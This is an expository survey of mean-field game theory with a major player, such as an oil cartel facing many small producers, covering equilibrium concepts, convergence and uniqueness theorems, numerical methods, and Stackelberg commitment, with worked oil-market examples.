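The major player and the minor players can each gain at most order $N^{-1/(d+4)}$ by deviating. With one-dimensional states this is $N^{-1/5}$, so halving the bound takes 32 times as many firms, compared with four times as many in Nguyen and Huang's result. The rate is slower mostly because the proof bounds the error in a whole distribution, which is harder to estimate from a sample than an average. These are upper bounds, and in the rig example the finite game approaches its limit at the faster of the two rates. The theorem assumes that the forward-backward system has a unique, well-behaved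 solution, and it considers only deviations below some fixed size.

### Plans and rules

Carmona and Zhu look for an open-loop equilibrium, in which the players follow plans that depend on the noise. In the proof, when the major player deviates, the minor players therefore keep taking the actions they would have taken on the original path, though their states may change. This determines how the theory applies to oil.

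In *An Alternative Approach to Mean Field Game with Major and Minor Players*, René Carmona and Peiqi Wang set up the game so that it covers both plans and rules. They look directly for a pair of strategies, $\varphi^0$ for the major player and $\varphi$ for the minor players, such that each is a best response:

$$(\hat\varphi^0, \hat\varphi) = \big(\varphi^{0,*}(\hat\varphi),\ \bar\varphi^*(\hat\varphi^0,\hat\varphi)\big).$$

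Carmona and Zhu find a minor player's best response by adding one extra minor player to a crowd that already follows $\varphi$. In equilibrium, the extra player's best response is also $\varphi$. The distribution comes from the crowd's strategy, so they don't have to fix a path $\mu_t$ first and check it at the end. Their model also lets the major player's action enter the minor players' dynamics and costs directly, as when a cartel's output helps set today's price.

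What changes from one version to the next is the set of strategies that the players may use:

- In the open-loop version, the major player's action depends on the history of its own noise, and a minor player's action depends on that history and on its own noise.
- In the closed-loop version, the major player responds to the path of its own state and to the current distribution. A minor player responds to these and to the path of its own state.
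- The Markovian version is the same except that only current states count, not past ones.

Carmona and Wang note that in an ordinary mean-field game, plans and rules often lead to the same solution in the limit. With a major player, the solutions may differ because the other players can respond to the effects of its deviations.

In the linear-quadratic model, we can write down what the major player expects. Take one type of minor player, with the dynamics and notation of Huang's model, and suppose that the major player changes its state by $\delta x_0$. The minor players' average then changes by $\delta\bar x$. If they follow open-loop plans,

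$$\frac{d}{dt}\delta\bar x = (A+F)\,\delta\bar x + G\,\delta x_0.$$

If they follow Markovian feedback rules,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\delta\bar x = \big(A + F - BR^{-1}B^{\mathsf T}(P_{11}+P_{13})\big)\delta\bar x + \big(G - BR^{-1}B^{\mathsf T}P_{12}\big)\delta x_0.$$

The matrix $G$ measures the major player's direct effect on the minor players' states, and $P_{12}$ measures how much the minor players change their own actions in response to the major player's state. An open-loop major player takes the direct effect into account but not the change in the minor players' actions.

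The capacity market from the discussion of Huang's method has $A = F = G = 0$, so under open-loop plans the cartel can't move the fringe. This matches Nguyen and Huang's calculation, even though the cartel's problem is now of the McKean-Vlasov type. Its price $\bar P$ still isn't zero, because it would much prefer a smaller fringe. Carmona and Zhu's solution keeps the cartel near the freezing capacity of 33.3, while feedback rules lead to Huang's 40.5.

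So letting the cartel control the distribution isn't enough by itself to make it steer the small firms. Where the cartel affects them only through the price, their strategies must also respond to what it does.

### The limit of the finite games

By 2018 there were several candidate solutions for a game with a major player: Carmona and Wang's equilibria, the master equations of Lasry and Lions, and the limit of the games with finitely many players. Cardaliaguet and colleagues showed that these lead to the same equilibrium for Markovian feedback strategies, which depend on current states. A smooth solution of the master equations gives Carmona and Wang's closed-loop equilibrium.

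For the finite games, they start from the system of $N+1$ coupled HJB equations, one for each player. Here $u^{N,0}$ is the major player's value in that system, and $V^0$ is its value in the master equations. They insert $V^0$, evaluated at the actual distribution of the $N$ firms, into the finite system and measure how far it is from being a solution. The sum over firms becomes the integral in the master equation, leaving a remainder of order $1/N$.

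Part of the remainder is easy to see in the two-year game in which the cartel adjusts its output. With $N$ firms, their independent disturbances don't cancel completely, and the cartel's equation contains an extra term

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2N}\frac{\partial^2 V^0}{\partial\bar x^2}.$$

For disturbances of strength 10, the factor in front is 0.5 with 100 firms and 0.005 with 10,000. Another part arises because each firm faces the distribution of the other $N-1$ firms rather than all $N$.

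Cardaliaguet and colleagues then follow the difference between the true and approximate values along the finite game's equilibrium path and show that it can't build up beyond the same order. For the major player,

$$\big|u^{N,0}(t,\mathbf x) - V^0(t,x_0,\mu^N)\big| \le \frac{C}{N}\Big(1 + \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N |x_i|\Big),$$

and the same bound holds for each minor player. This is much faster than $N^{-1/5}$, but the comparison isn't quite fair. It measures the error in the players' values, not the gain from deviating, and it relies on the values being smooth functions of the distribution.

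The convergence theorem assumes that both systems have smooth solutions and that the Hamiltonians have bounded slopes. A quadratic cost of acting gives a Hamiltonian of the form $p^2/2$, whose slope is unbounded, so the theorem does not cover the linear-quadratic games that most of the explicit solutions come from.

Cardaliaguet and colleagues cite Carmona and Zhu among the approaches that lead to the same equilibrium. This is true of Carmona and Zhu's two-player format, which also works with feedback strategies, but not always of the open-loop equilibrium they calculate with it, as the capacity market shows.

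### The linear-quadratic case

In 2021, Huang compared methods for solving the linear-quadratic game. The 2010 method has a solution exactly when the master equations have one that is quadratic in the states and the minor players' averages. In that case, both solutions prescribe the same actions. This holds for any finite number of types of minor player. The theorem doesn't rule out other solutions to the master equations that aren't quadratic.

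The second comparison is with the finite games, where every player sees everyone's state. A feedback equilibrium of such a game comes from solving $N+1$ coupled Riccati equations for matrices whose dimensions grow with $N$. Huang calls the game asymptotically solvable if these equations have solutions for all large $N$ and the solutions stay bounded as $N$ grows.

When the minor players are identical, the major player's large matrix contains only three different blocks, and each minor player's contains only six. After rescaling, these nine blocks converge to the solution of nine equations, which are the equations of the 2010 method in another notation. So for one type of minor player, the 2010 method has a solution if and only if the game is asymptotically solvable.

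Without a major player, the corresponding statement can fail: a consistent path may exist even though the finite games aren't asymptotically solvable. The opening example of expanding oil firms shows how this can happen if we change $\beta$ from 1 to $-1$, so that the price rises with output. Over two years, there is still exactly one path that satisfies the consistency condition,

$$\bar x(t) = -60 + 80\,\frac{\cos(2-t)}{\cos 2}.$$

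This path solves the equations but makes no economic sense, since output becomes negative. The matching feedback rule is to expand at the rate $(60 + \bar x)\tan(2-t)$, and the tangent becomes infinite after about 0.43 years. The path continues past that time because $\bar x$ is exactly $-60$ then. No consistent path starts from any other level at that time. Solving only for a path can miss this problem, whereas a feedback rule has to work from every level. Huang's method for games with a major player solves for a rule from the start, because it treats the average as a state.

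Carmona and Wang had solved the closed-loop linear-quadratic game but hadn't compared their solution with Huang's, and the two sets of equations look different. Firoozi (2020), in *LQG Mean Field Games with a Major Agent*, proved that they are equivalent.

The methods differ mainly in how they set up a minor player's problem. Huang gives the minor player three states: its own, the major player's and the average. Carmona and Wang give it only its own state and treat the other two as external random inputs. A single minor player affects neither of them, so its best action is the same in both setups. In Huang's larger Riccati equation, only the first row of blocks enters the minor player's strategy, and Firoozi shows that this row satisfies a closed set of equations. These are the same as Carmona and Wang's equations after reordering the states and adjusting for a factor of two in the costs.

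Firoozi's proof covers identical minor players over a finite horizon, with strategies that are linear in the current states and the average. Firoozi is wrong to describe Carmona and Zhu's example as a comparison with Huang's 2010 solution, because Huang's major player doesn't hold the distribution fixed. In the rig market, Huang's 2010 method gives the same answer as Carmona and Zhu's, because the small firms do nothing, whichever rule they are allowed to use.

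The two markets together separate the three kinds of solution:

| | Rig market: initial rate of cutting | Capacity market: long-run cartel capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution held fixed | 12.6 | 33.3 |
| Open-loop plans, distribution responds | 17.4 | 33.3 |
| Markovian feedback rules | 17.4 | 40.5 |

Carmona and Zhu's solution belongs in the middle row, along with Carmona and Wang's open-loop version. The bottom row contains Huang's solution, the quadratic solution of the master equations, Carmona and Wang's Markovian version and, for identical minor players, the limit of the finite feedback games. In the capacity market, the solutions in these two rows differ whichever method is used, because they are based on different assumptions about what the small firms respond to.

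The equivalence results don't cover closed-loop strategies that depend on the past as well as the present. Under a Markovian rule, small producers respond the same way to two cartels if capacity and the state of the small producers are the same in both cases, even if one cartel has kept its announced cuts for ten years and the other has broken every one. If small producers judge a cartel's next announcement by its record, the model would have to include that record as another state variable.

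## When is there exactly one equilibrium, and how can it be computed?

For an ordinary mean-field game, the standard proof of uniqueness takes only a few lines. Suppose the game of expanding oil firms had two equilibria, with average outputs $\bar x_1$ and $\bar x_2$ and price paths $p_1$ and $p_2$. At the prices $p_1$, firms earn at least as much from the first equilibrium's plans as from the second's, and at the prices $p_2$ the reverse holds. Adding the two inequalities cancels the costs and leaves

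$$\int_0^T (p_1-p_2)(\bar x_1-\bar x_2)\,dt \ \ge\ 0.$$

But the price falls with output, so $p_1-p_2 = -\beta(\bar x_1-\bar x_2)$ and the left side equals $-\beta\int(\bar x_1-\bar x_2)^2dt$. Both statements can hold only if the two paths are the same.

The general version of this property is the Lasry-Lions monotonicity condition. If $f(x,\mu)$ is the profit of a small player in state $x$ when the distribution is $\mu$, the condition is

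$$\int \big(f(x,\mu')-f(x,\mu)\big)\,(\mu'-\mu)(dx)\ \le\ 0$$

for any two distributions. Roughly, small players dislike crowds: states that become more common become less profitable.

### Why a cartel upsets the argument

With a cartel, and a demand slope of 1, the prices in two equilibria differ by $-(Q_1-Q_2)-(q_1-q_2)$. The same steps now give

$$\int_0^T (Q_1-Q_2)^2\,dt + \int_0^T (q_1-q_2)(Q_1-Q_2)\,dt \ \le\ 0.$$

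The second term is negative if the cartel produces less in the equilibrium where the fringe produces more. If the cartel cuts output by more than the fringe adds, two equilibria can exist. The price is then higher in the equilibrium with the larger fringe, so it is optimal for each small firm to expand when the others do.

A cartel that freezes the fringe never cuts that much when demand is linear. Its profit contains the term $-q^2$, and adding its own two inequalities gives

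$$2\int_0^T (q_1-q_2)^2\,dt \ \le\ -\int_0^T (q_1-q_2)(Q_1-Q_2)\,dt.$$

The cartel's output therefore differs between the two equilibria by at most half as much as the fringe's, measured by root mean square over the horizon. The second term in the fringe's inequality can then cancel at most half of the first, which forces the two equilibria to coincide. So the open-loop equilibrium of the linear oil market is unique over any horizon.

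This proof fails when the small firms follow feedback rules. The cartel then chooses its output partly to influence theirs, so its problem has no fixed path $Q$ and we cannot use the last inequality. Delarue and Mou study this kind of equilibrium. They say it is harder than a game with an outside source of shared noise because the distribution depends on the major player's own strategy.

An invented example shows how several equilibria can arise. A cartel either defends a price at which small firms earn a margin of 40 per unit, or lets the price fall until they earn nothing. The small firms must build capacity beforehand, at a cost of $Q^2/2$ for capacity $Q$. If they expect the cartel to defend the price with probability $P$, they build $Q = 40P$. The cartel steps in only when a glut threatens, which happens if the fringe's capacity plus a random disturbance in its own exceeds 20. With a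 normally distributed disturbance of mean zero and standard deviation $s$, consistency requires

$$P = \Phi\Big(\frac{40P-20}{s}\Big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function.

For $s = 10$ there are three solutions, with $P$ equal to about 0.03, 0.5 and 0.97. The fringe builds 1.2, 20 or 38.8, and in each case its expectation is correct. For $s = 20$ only the middle solution remains.

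### How noise helps

When $s$ is 10, an extra unit of fringe capacity near 20 raises the probability of a defence by about 4 percentage points. The fringe responds by building another 1.6 units, which raises the probability further and leads to still more building. When $s$ is 20, the first unit leads to only 0.8 more, and later additions shrink toward zero. The change from self-reinforcing to shrinking additions occurs at $s = 40/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 16.

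Delarue and Mou prove a dynamic counterpart. They assume that the small players satisfy the monotonicity condition, that payoffs from the players' states are bounded and smooth, and that noise of strength $\sigma_0$ acts on the major player's state. Then, for every horizon $T$, the game has exactly one equilibrium and the pair of master equations has exactly one smooth solution if $\sigma_0$ exceeds a threshold $\sigma_0^*(T)$. They believe this is the first such result for horizons of arbitrary length.

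Their proof relies on Girsanov's theorem, which turns a change in the drift of a noisy process into a change in the probabilities of its paths. We can therefore treat the cartel's possible paths as pure noise, with its strategy making some of them more likely. For a given random path of the cartel, the fringe has a single response because of monotonicity. The cartel's strategy affects that response only by changing the probabilities, and the stronger the noise, the less any strategy changes them.

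Suppose there is an even chance that a cartel is expanding by 5 units a year more than usual, and an observer watches its output for two years before guessing whether it is. The best possible guess is right 64% of the time if $\sigma_0 = 10$, but only 53% of the time if $\sigma_0 = 50$. With the larger $\sigma_0$, small firms have less reason to respond to the difference between the two strategies, which weakens the loop between them and the cartel.

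Delarue and Mou use this to bound the slopes of the value functions. With those bounds, they can construct the equilibrium over a short interval before the final date, then over the interval before that, and so on back to the start.

The threshold can depend on the horizon, since the loop has more time to build up in a longer game. Delarue and Mou obtain a single threshold for all horizons by assuming that the effect of each side's state on the other's running payoff fades out over time, fast enough that the total effect is bounded. This assumption fits oil poorly, because the cartel and the fringe sell at a common price for as long as both produce.

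Noise also has no effect in the linear-quadratic game. The players' rules are straight lines, and averaging a straight line over a bell curve returns the same line. If the equations for the coefficients of these lines have no finite solution, adding noise to the cartel's capacity won't produce one. This is consistent with the theorem, which requires bounded payoffs. The benefit therefore comes from noise smoothing a sharp response, such as the cartel's decision to defend the price, and not from uncertainty as such. Without noise, a large player's response can even jump, as it does in one model of oil storage.

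Delarue and Mou's uniqueness result also applies only among equilibria in which the cartel's shocks determine the path of the market and the small firms' rule changes at a bounded rate as the distribution changes. It does not rule out another equilibrium in which the fringe expands abruptly once its total capacity passes some level.

### Weak ties and short horizons

Other theorems don't require a minimum amount of noise. Huang and Tang (2022), in *Mean Field Games with Major and Minor Agents*, assume instead that the two sides affect each other only weakly. The constant $l_{x^0}$ bounds how strongly the major player's state affects the small players' marginal costs, and $l_m$ bounds how strongly the distribution affects the major player. They prove that there is exactly one solution if the product $l_{x^0}l_m$ is small enough and the distribution has little effect on the small players' dynamics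 compared with the curvature of their cost of acting.

Limiting the product makes sense because feedback requires the cartel and the fringe to react to each other. If the fringe ignores the cartel, it doesn't matter how strongly the cartel reacts to the fringe. Huang and Tang prove the result by multiplying the interacting parts of the equations by a factor. They start with the factor at zero, where the solution is obvious, and increase it to one in small steps.

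The limit on the product is very strict. In their proof it is at most

$$\frac{1}{24\,(L+1)^5\,(T+1)^3},$$

where $L$ bounds the other coefficients. For the two-year game between an expanding cartel and fringe, $L$ has to be at least 2, so the product would have to be below 1/157,000. It is actually 1. Yet the game has a unique open-loop equilibrium, by the argument above, so the condition is far from necessary.

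In Huang and Tang's model, the major player takes the distribution as given when it optimises, its state doesn't appear in the small players' dynamics, and all players follow plans that depend on the noise. In the capacity market, this setup leads to the freezing outcome. When $N$ actual firms use the solution, it is an approximate Nash equilibrium with an error of order $N^{-1/2}$, compared with $N^{-1/5}$ in Carmona and Zhu's theorem for one-dimensional states. The faster rate requires the distribution to enter every formula through averages. A price that depends on total output meets this requirement.

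Over short horizons, much weaker assumptions are enough for uniqueness, because the loop has too little time to build up. *Local Well-posedness of General Mean Field Game Master Equations* (Mou, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) proves that a unique smooth solution exists when the coefficients are smooth and the horizon is short enough. Earlier work on the pair of master equations required independent noise on every small player, but Mou and colleagues allow this noise to vanish, which suits a fringe whose wells decline predictably.

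Their method first expresses the effect of a change in the distribution through linear equations of the same kind as the original system. They can then apply the method again to these linear equations to find second derivatives. For a game with a major player, they first assume that the small players respond to the major player's noise instead of its state. This leads to the same master equations, and they use the solution to construct an equilibrium of the real game.

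Meynard requires even less smoothness. In a Lipschitz solution, the major player's value and the small players' marginal values change at a bounded rate as the states and the distribution change, but they need not be differentiable in the distribution. Any positive noise on the major player guarantees that such a solution exists over a short enough horizon.

The solution can then be extended backward in time as long as those rates of change stay bounded. Meynard compares this with the equation $dy/dt = y^2$, $y(0)=1$, whose solution $1/(1-t)$ exists only until $t = 1$. In a linear-quadratic game, the rates of change are the coefficients of the players' rules, and the extension fails when a coefficient grows without bound before the calculation reaches the present, as Huang found.

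For long horizons, Meynard again needs noise above a threshold, but replaces Delarue and Mou's monotonicity condition with one that involves both sides. It builds on displacement monotonicity, which pairs each small player in one distribution with a player in another and compares their marginal costs. If $g$ is the marginal cost of being in a given state, the condition for small players alone is

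$$\mathbb E\big[(g(X,\mathcal L(X))-g(Y,\mathcal L(Y)))\,(X-Y)\big]\ \ge\ 0.$$

The joint version adds the major player's state and limits its interaction with the small players. This restricts the game more, but a single threshold can then work for every time horizon without the major and small players having to become independent. This version seems better suited to oil, because the dominant producer and its competitors always share a price.

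### Which oil markets do the theorems cover?

The answer depends mostly on whether output is a state or an action. The results in all four works cover a price set by capacities that change gradually, as in the capacity market. An application would also need to meet each theorem's other conditions, for example by capping the price and the cartel's capacity so that profits are bounded.

Only Meynard's theorems cover small players who interact through their current actions. They can describe a fringe that chooses its output anew at each moment, as long as the cartel's output adjusts gradually.

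| | Horizon | Noise on the major player | Main further condition | Market with one price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Tang | Any, but the ties allowed depend on it | No minimum | Weak ties between the two sides | Output as a state, with a cartel that freezes the fringe |
| Delarue and Mou | Any | Above a threshold | Small players dislike crowds | Output as a state |
| Meynard, short horizons | Short | Any positive amount | Bounded rates of change | Fringe output may be an action; cartel output must be a state |
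| Meynard, long horizons | Any | Above a threshold | Joint monotonicity | As in the row above |
| Mou and colleagues | Short | No minimum | Smooth coefficients | Output as a state |

The theorems prove that thresholds and short horizons exist but don't give their values in barrels or months. They also assume that states move along a whole line or, in Delarue and Mou's case, around a closed loop, so they don't cover a firm that leaves the market when its reserves reach zero.

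### Computing the linear-quadratic case

When dynamics are linear and costs quadratic, a computer can solve the game by following a few numbers backward from the final date. In the two-year game, let the cartel expand at the rate $\delta_0-\alpha_0x_0-\gamma_0\bar x$ and each small firm at the rate $\delta-\beta x_0-\gamma\bar x$. Write $\tau$ for the time left and $\zeta$ for minus the second derivative of the cartel's value in $\bar x$. Putting these rules into the pair of master equations gives

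$$\frac{d\alpha_0}{d\tau} = 2-\alpha_0^2-2\beta\gamma_0, \qquad \frac{d\gamma_0}{d\tau} = 1-\gamma_0(\alpha_0+\gamma)-\beta\zeta, \qquad \frac{d\zeta}{d\tau} = -\gamma_0^2-2\gamma\zeta,$$

$$\frac{d\beta}{d\tau} = 1-\beta(\alpha_0+\gamma), \qquad \frac{d\gamma}{d\tau} = 1-\gamma^2-\beta\gamma_0.$$

All five start from zero at the final date, because expanding is worth nothing then. With two years left, $\beta$ is 0.52 and $\alpha_0$ is about 1.17, which are the responses reported earlier for a cut of 10. The constants $\delta$ and $\delta_0$ follow from linear equations. None of the equations contains the noise strength $\sigma_0$.

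With more types of firm or more states per firm, these numbers become matrices, but the procedure is the same.

### Why a distribution is a difficult argument

Outside the linear-quadratic case, the unknown functions depend on the whole distribution. The problem can be made manageable by giving each firm a finite number of states. Suppose a small firm is either idle or producing, and the cartel's output is either low or high. A player can switch at rate $a$ by paying $a^2/2$ per unit of time. The distribution is then a single number, the share $m$ of small firms that are producing.

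Let $V_i(t,m)$ be the cartel's value when its output is at level $i$, and let $D_i(t,m)$ be the amount by which a producing firm's value exceeds an idle firm's. Write $j$ for the cartel's other output level, $W_i = \max(V_j-V_i,0)$ for the rate at which the cartel switches to it, and $D^+$ and $D^-$ for $\max(D,0)$ and $\max(-D,0)$. The share of producing firms changes at the rate $M_i = (1-m)D_i^+ - mD_i^-$, and the master equations become

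$$\frac{\partial V_i}{\partial t} + \pi_i(m) + \tfrac12W_i^2 + M_i\frac{\partial V_i}{\partial m} = 0,$$

$$\frac{\partial D_i}{\partial t} + r_i(m) + \tfrac12(D_i^-)^2 - \tfrac12(D_i^+)^2 + W_i(D_j-D_i) + M_i\frac{\partial D_i}{\partial m} = 0,$$

where $\pi_i$ is the cartel's profit and $r_i$ a producing firm's.

These are partial differential equations for four functions of two variables, so a program can solve them on a grid. They contain no second derivatives in $m$, so nothing smooths the solution in that direction. If producing becomes more attractive when more firms produce, the solution can develop jumps. A coarse grid blurs these jumps much as noise would, so the program may return one smooth-looking solution even when the equations have several.

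The difficulty grows quickly with the number of states. If we record each share to the nearest percentage point, a grid needs

- 101 points for two states,
- 5,151 for three,
- 4.6 million for five,
- and about 4.3 trillion for ten.

Even if oil firms are sorted into only ten classes by remaining reserves, a full grid over possible distributions of firms is impractical. Practical methods therefore track a few summary numbers, such as average reserves, or fit a flexible function (often a neural network) to values at sampled distributions. Both approaches introduce an error that the convergence theorems for the exact equations don't cover.

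### Iterating towards an equilibrium

A natural way to find an equilibrium is to guess the fringe's path, compute the best response, use the result as the next guess and repeat. Chan and Sircar use this kind of iteration for producers with finite reserves. The method can fail even when the equilibrium is unique. In the opening example of expanding firms, with no cartel, the equilibrium average output after two years is 49.4. If the first guess is that output stays at 20, the next three iterations give 100, −33.3 and 183.6. The error changes sign and grows by a factor of about 1.6 each time. With this demand curve, the simple iteration converges only for horizons shorter than $\pi/2$ years.

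Taking smaller steps fixes this. In fictitious play, players respond to the average of all earlier responses instead of the latest one. The average gives final outputs of 100, 33.3, 47.3 and 48.6, and after $n$ rounds the error in the whole path is at most of order $1/n$. Moving halfway to the best response each time works faster here. It gives 60, 46.7 and 50.4, and the root-mean-square error at least halves in every round.

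Both fixes depend on the price falling as output rises, the same property that gives uniqueness. If the price rose with output, each firm would expand more when the others did, and over two years, moving part of the way would slow the divergence but not stop it. For producers of exhaustible resources without a major player, *Learning equilibria in Cournot mean field games of controls* proves that a learning algorithm converges.

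A major player makes each round take much more computation, because the fringe's path now depends on the cartel's shocks. With only one upward or downward shock a month, there are $2^{24}$, or about 16.8 million, possible histories over two years. A program can avoid storing them by iterating on rules instead of paths, as in the capacity market. Reinforcement learning also avoids the need for explicit equations by estimating a good rule from simulated play, but this adds sampling error to every round.

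Cautious updates alone may not lead to the equilibrium when the two sides react in opposite directions. Suppose a cartel expands to punish a growing fringe, while the fringe shrinks when the cartel expands. Let $x$ and $y$ be the cartel's and the fringe's deviations from equilibrium. If each round adds $0.5y$ to $x$ and subtracts $0.5x$ from $y$, the pair circles the equilibrium and moves about 12% further away each round.

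An extragradient method takes the same step as a trial, works out the reactions there, and then applies them from the original point. In the example, the distance now shrinks by 10% a round. Meynard extends this method to games with a major player. Each iteration solves forward and backward equations in time that are no longer coupled, and under the joint monotonicity condition the error falls by at least a fixed proportion per iteration.

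One can check a computed answer by measuring its exploitability, which is how much each player would gain by deviating from it. For a small firm, this means solving one control problem against the computed path. For the cartel, it also means recomputing the fringe's path after the deviation. Without this step, the check would wrongly show the fixed-path solution of the rig market to be exact.

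## What changes if the large player can commit in advance?

Suppose a cartel announces how much oil it will pump over the next two years, and the small producers believe it. They then base their drilling on the announcement, so the cartel can choose its production plan with their response in mind. A player that commits first in this way is called a Stackelberg leader, and it can change the rule the small firms follow. In most of the dynamic games so far, the cartel chose its strategy at the same time as the small firms and could at best exploit the rule they already followed.

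### A promise for next year

Suppose there are two dates. At the first, the small firms pay $20Q + Q^2/2$ to drill wells with a total capacity of $Q$. At the second, the cartel produces $q$ at a cost of 10 a unit, and everyone sells at the price $100 - q - Q$. The small firms drill before they see $q$, so they build $Q = (80 - q^e)/2$, where $q^e$ is the output they expect from the cartel.

Costs and demand are the same as in the one-period market, so the cartel's best announcement is the steering output of 50, which earns it 1,250 if the firms believe it and drill only 15. By the second date, however, the firms can't quickly add the wells they didn't drill, and the cartel would rather cut its output to 37.5, as in the one-period market. A plan is time-inconsistent if the player who made it will later want to abandon it even though nothing unexpected has happened. Firms that foresee the cut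 drill 23.3, and the cartel earns 1,111, the same as if it had made no announcement and 139 less than if it could not change its mind.

How large a promise can the cartel make credible? If it promises $q$ and the firms drill accordingly, breaking the promise gains it

$$\left(\tfrac34 q - 25\right)^2.$$

The cartel's gain from breaking its promise is zero if it promised an output of 33.3 and 156 if it promised 50. The firms can therefore believe a promise of 50 if breaking it would cost the cartel at least 156 in later business. A cost of 50 is enough to support a promise of 42.8, which earns the cartel 1,224 and captures about four-fifths of the possible gain from commitment.

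Visible investment also helps the cartel commit. Suppose its cost of 10 is for building capacity, and it pays this at the first date, when outsiders can see it. Pumping is then free at the second date, so the cartel has less reason to hold back, though extra output still lowers the price. It can credibly promise an output of at most 40, for a profit of 1,200.

A better device is to sell part of the oil in advance. If the cartel has already sold 25 units at a fixed price of 35, a higher price at the second date benefits it only on the remaining units. Once the fringe has drilled 15, the cartel's best output is then the promised 50, so it has no reason to break its promise. Maskin and Newbery (1990) study the same problem on the buyers' side in *Disadvantageous Oil Tariffs and Dynamic Consistency*. They find that a large oil importer that can't commit to its future tariffs may be worse off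 than if it could impose none, and that futures markets and storage may remove its incentive to depart from the tariffs it announced.

### The followers' game inside the leader's

With many dates and a continuum of followers, the leader's problem has two steps:

1. For each strategy $u^0$ that the leader might announce, solve the followers' mean-field game with $u^0$ fixed. Call the resulting path of the distribution $\mu[u^0]$.
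2. Choose the $u^0$ that maximises the leader's payoff $J^0(u^0, \mu[u^0])$.

Bensoussan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On Convergence Rates of General N-Player Stackelberg Games*, describe the large player's problem as a control problem with fixed-point problems nested inside it. Each candidate strategy requires solving a whole mean-field game. Alain Bensoussan, Michael Chau and Phillip Yam set out the framework in *Mean Field Games with a Dominating Player* (2014), where they call the leader a "dominating player".

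In Carmona and Zhu's model, the major player also shifts the distribution of small players, but in the open-loop equilibrium the small players keep to their plans when the major player deviates. When a dominating player announces its strategy in advance, the small players adjust their plans to it. This adjustment makes a large difference in an oil market where the cartel affects its rivals only through the price.

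Return to the two-year game of expanding firms, with a price of $130 - q - \bar x$, unit costs of 40 for the fringe and 10 for the cartel, and an initial fringe output of 20. Let the cartel now choose any output path $q(t)$ at no adjustment cost. For each path, the fringe's equilibrium is the one solution of

$$\bar x'' = \bar x + q - 90, \qquad \bar x(0) = 20, \quad \bar x'(2) = 0.$$

That completes the first step. In the second, the cartel maximises $\int_0^2 (120 - q - \bar x)\,q\,dt$, subject to this equation. Its best output is

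$$q = \frac{120 - \bar x + \psi}{2}, \qquad \psi' = -\lambda, \quad \psi(0) = 0,$$

where $\lambda$ is the value to the cartel of one more unit of fringe capacity, a negative number. Without $\psi$, this is the formula for a cartel that freezes the fringe. The new term is the reward for having promised output at time $t$: a lower price then makes investment less attractive at every earlier moment. It starts at zero because there is no earlier investment to discourage, and it grows from there.

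| | Cartel output at start | After one year | After two years | Final fringe output | Final price | Cartel's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartel commits to a path | 50 | 72.5 | 80 | 15.7 | 34.3 | 4,331 |
| Both sides choose plans at once | 50 | 41.6 | 39.2 | 41.6 | 49.2 | 3,643 |

The cartel raises its profit by 19% by committing in advance to oversupply the market. The price is below the fringe's unit cost for much of the second year, and firms that expect this hardly expand.

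The formula also shows why the cartel would be tempted to abandon its plan. After a year, the plan calls for an output of 72.5. If the cartel could draw up a new plan then, it would reset $\psi$ to zero, because the first year's investment decisions are already past. It would cut output to 50.9, raising the price from 39.4 to 60.9. The same would happen at any later date, so the small firms have no reason to believe the original plan unless something binds the cartel to it.

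To apply the solution to $N$ actual firms, we need an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium. This allows one margin of error for the followers, whose strategies must be nearly a Nash equilibrium for any announcement, and another for the leader. Bensoussan and colleagues derive upper bounds on both errors that shrink at the same rate as $N$ grows. In their model, each follower reacts to the leader's policy after its own delay, which it keeps secret. If a follower's state has fewer than four components and the leader's actions don't change the strength of the noise in that state, the bound is of order $N^{-1/6}$, so halving it takes 64 times as many firms. The bound improves to $N^{-1/4}$ when the delays can take only discrete values, such as whole weeks. When the distribution enters the equations linearly and separately from the other variables, the rate is $N^{-1/2}$ regardless of the number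 of components.

In most recent applications, the leader is a public authority. In *Mean Field Stackelberg Game for Production and Carbon Emission Reduction* (Bo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a regulator adjusts product prices to keep many regions under an emissions cap. In *Mean Field Games for Renewable Energy Development* (Campi and Wu, 2026), a planner subsidises or taxes new generating capacity. Commitment is easier to defend as an assumption in these cases than for a cartel of sovereign states, because a government can write its policy into law, while no court can enforce the cartel's announcements.

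### An advantage without a promise

Bertucci and colleagues take another route to the large player's dominance. They keep Nash equilibrium, with strategies that depend on the current state, and build the advantage into the game itself. In one version, the major player's action $\alpha$ multiplies the small players' ability to act. Their Hamiltonian has the form

$$H = \alpha\tilde H + V\cdot p,$$

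where $p$ is the slope of a small player's value function. By choosing $\alpha = 0$, the major player removes their control and makes them move along the path $V$. In another version it can end the game for everyone, as a regulator does by closing a market. An equilibrium may then exist only if the major player randomises the moment at which it stops, and the small players plan for the chance that it will.

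Unlike a regulator, an oil cartel can't usually order outsiders to stop drilling. The third advantage, a longer horizon than its rivals have, suits a cartel better. Bertucci and colleagues suggest their limit of short-sighted small players as a simpler setting for Stackelberg-like equilibria. This limit also removes the problem of credibility, because rivals who think only about today ignore promises about next year, so the cartel gains nothing by making such a promise and has no temptation to break one.

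### Oil that runs out

Economists met time inconsistency in models where the fringe's state is the oil left in the ground. Such a fringe has good reason to look ahead. A firm that sells a barrel today earns the price minus its extraction cost $k^f$ and can invest the money at the interest rate $r$. If that margin grew more slowly than $r$, every firm would sell at once, and if it grew faster, every firm would wait. A fringe that sells over a period of time therefore requires

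$$p(t) = k^f + \lambda^f e^{rt},$$

where $\lambda^f$ is the value of a barrel in the ground at the outset. This is Hotelling's rule, after the economist Harold Hotelling, who published it in 1931. With $k^f = 39$ and an interest rate of 2.8%, a price of 80 has to rise to about 93 in ten years.

In Salant's 1976 model, the cartel and the fringe choose their extraction plans at the same time. The fringe takes the price path as given, and the cartel takes the fringe's extraction as given. Both sell at first, and the cartel holds back enough oil to be the only seller once the fringe has run out. Neither side's plan relies on influencing the other's, so neither has a reason to revise it later. Karp and Newbery (1991), in *OPEC and the U.S. Oil Import Tariff*, confirm that such plans are time-consistent.

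Richard Gilbert modelled the cartel as a leader in 1978. Suppose, for example, that the cartel's extraction cost is 16 and the fringe's is 39. Along the fringe's price path, the cartel's margin is the fringe's margin plus 23. The fringe's margin has the same present value at every date, but the extra 23 is worth more the sooner the cartel receives it, so the cartel wants to sell first. The fringe is willing to wait because it is indifferent about when it sells along that path.

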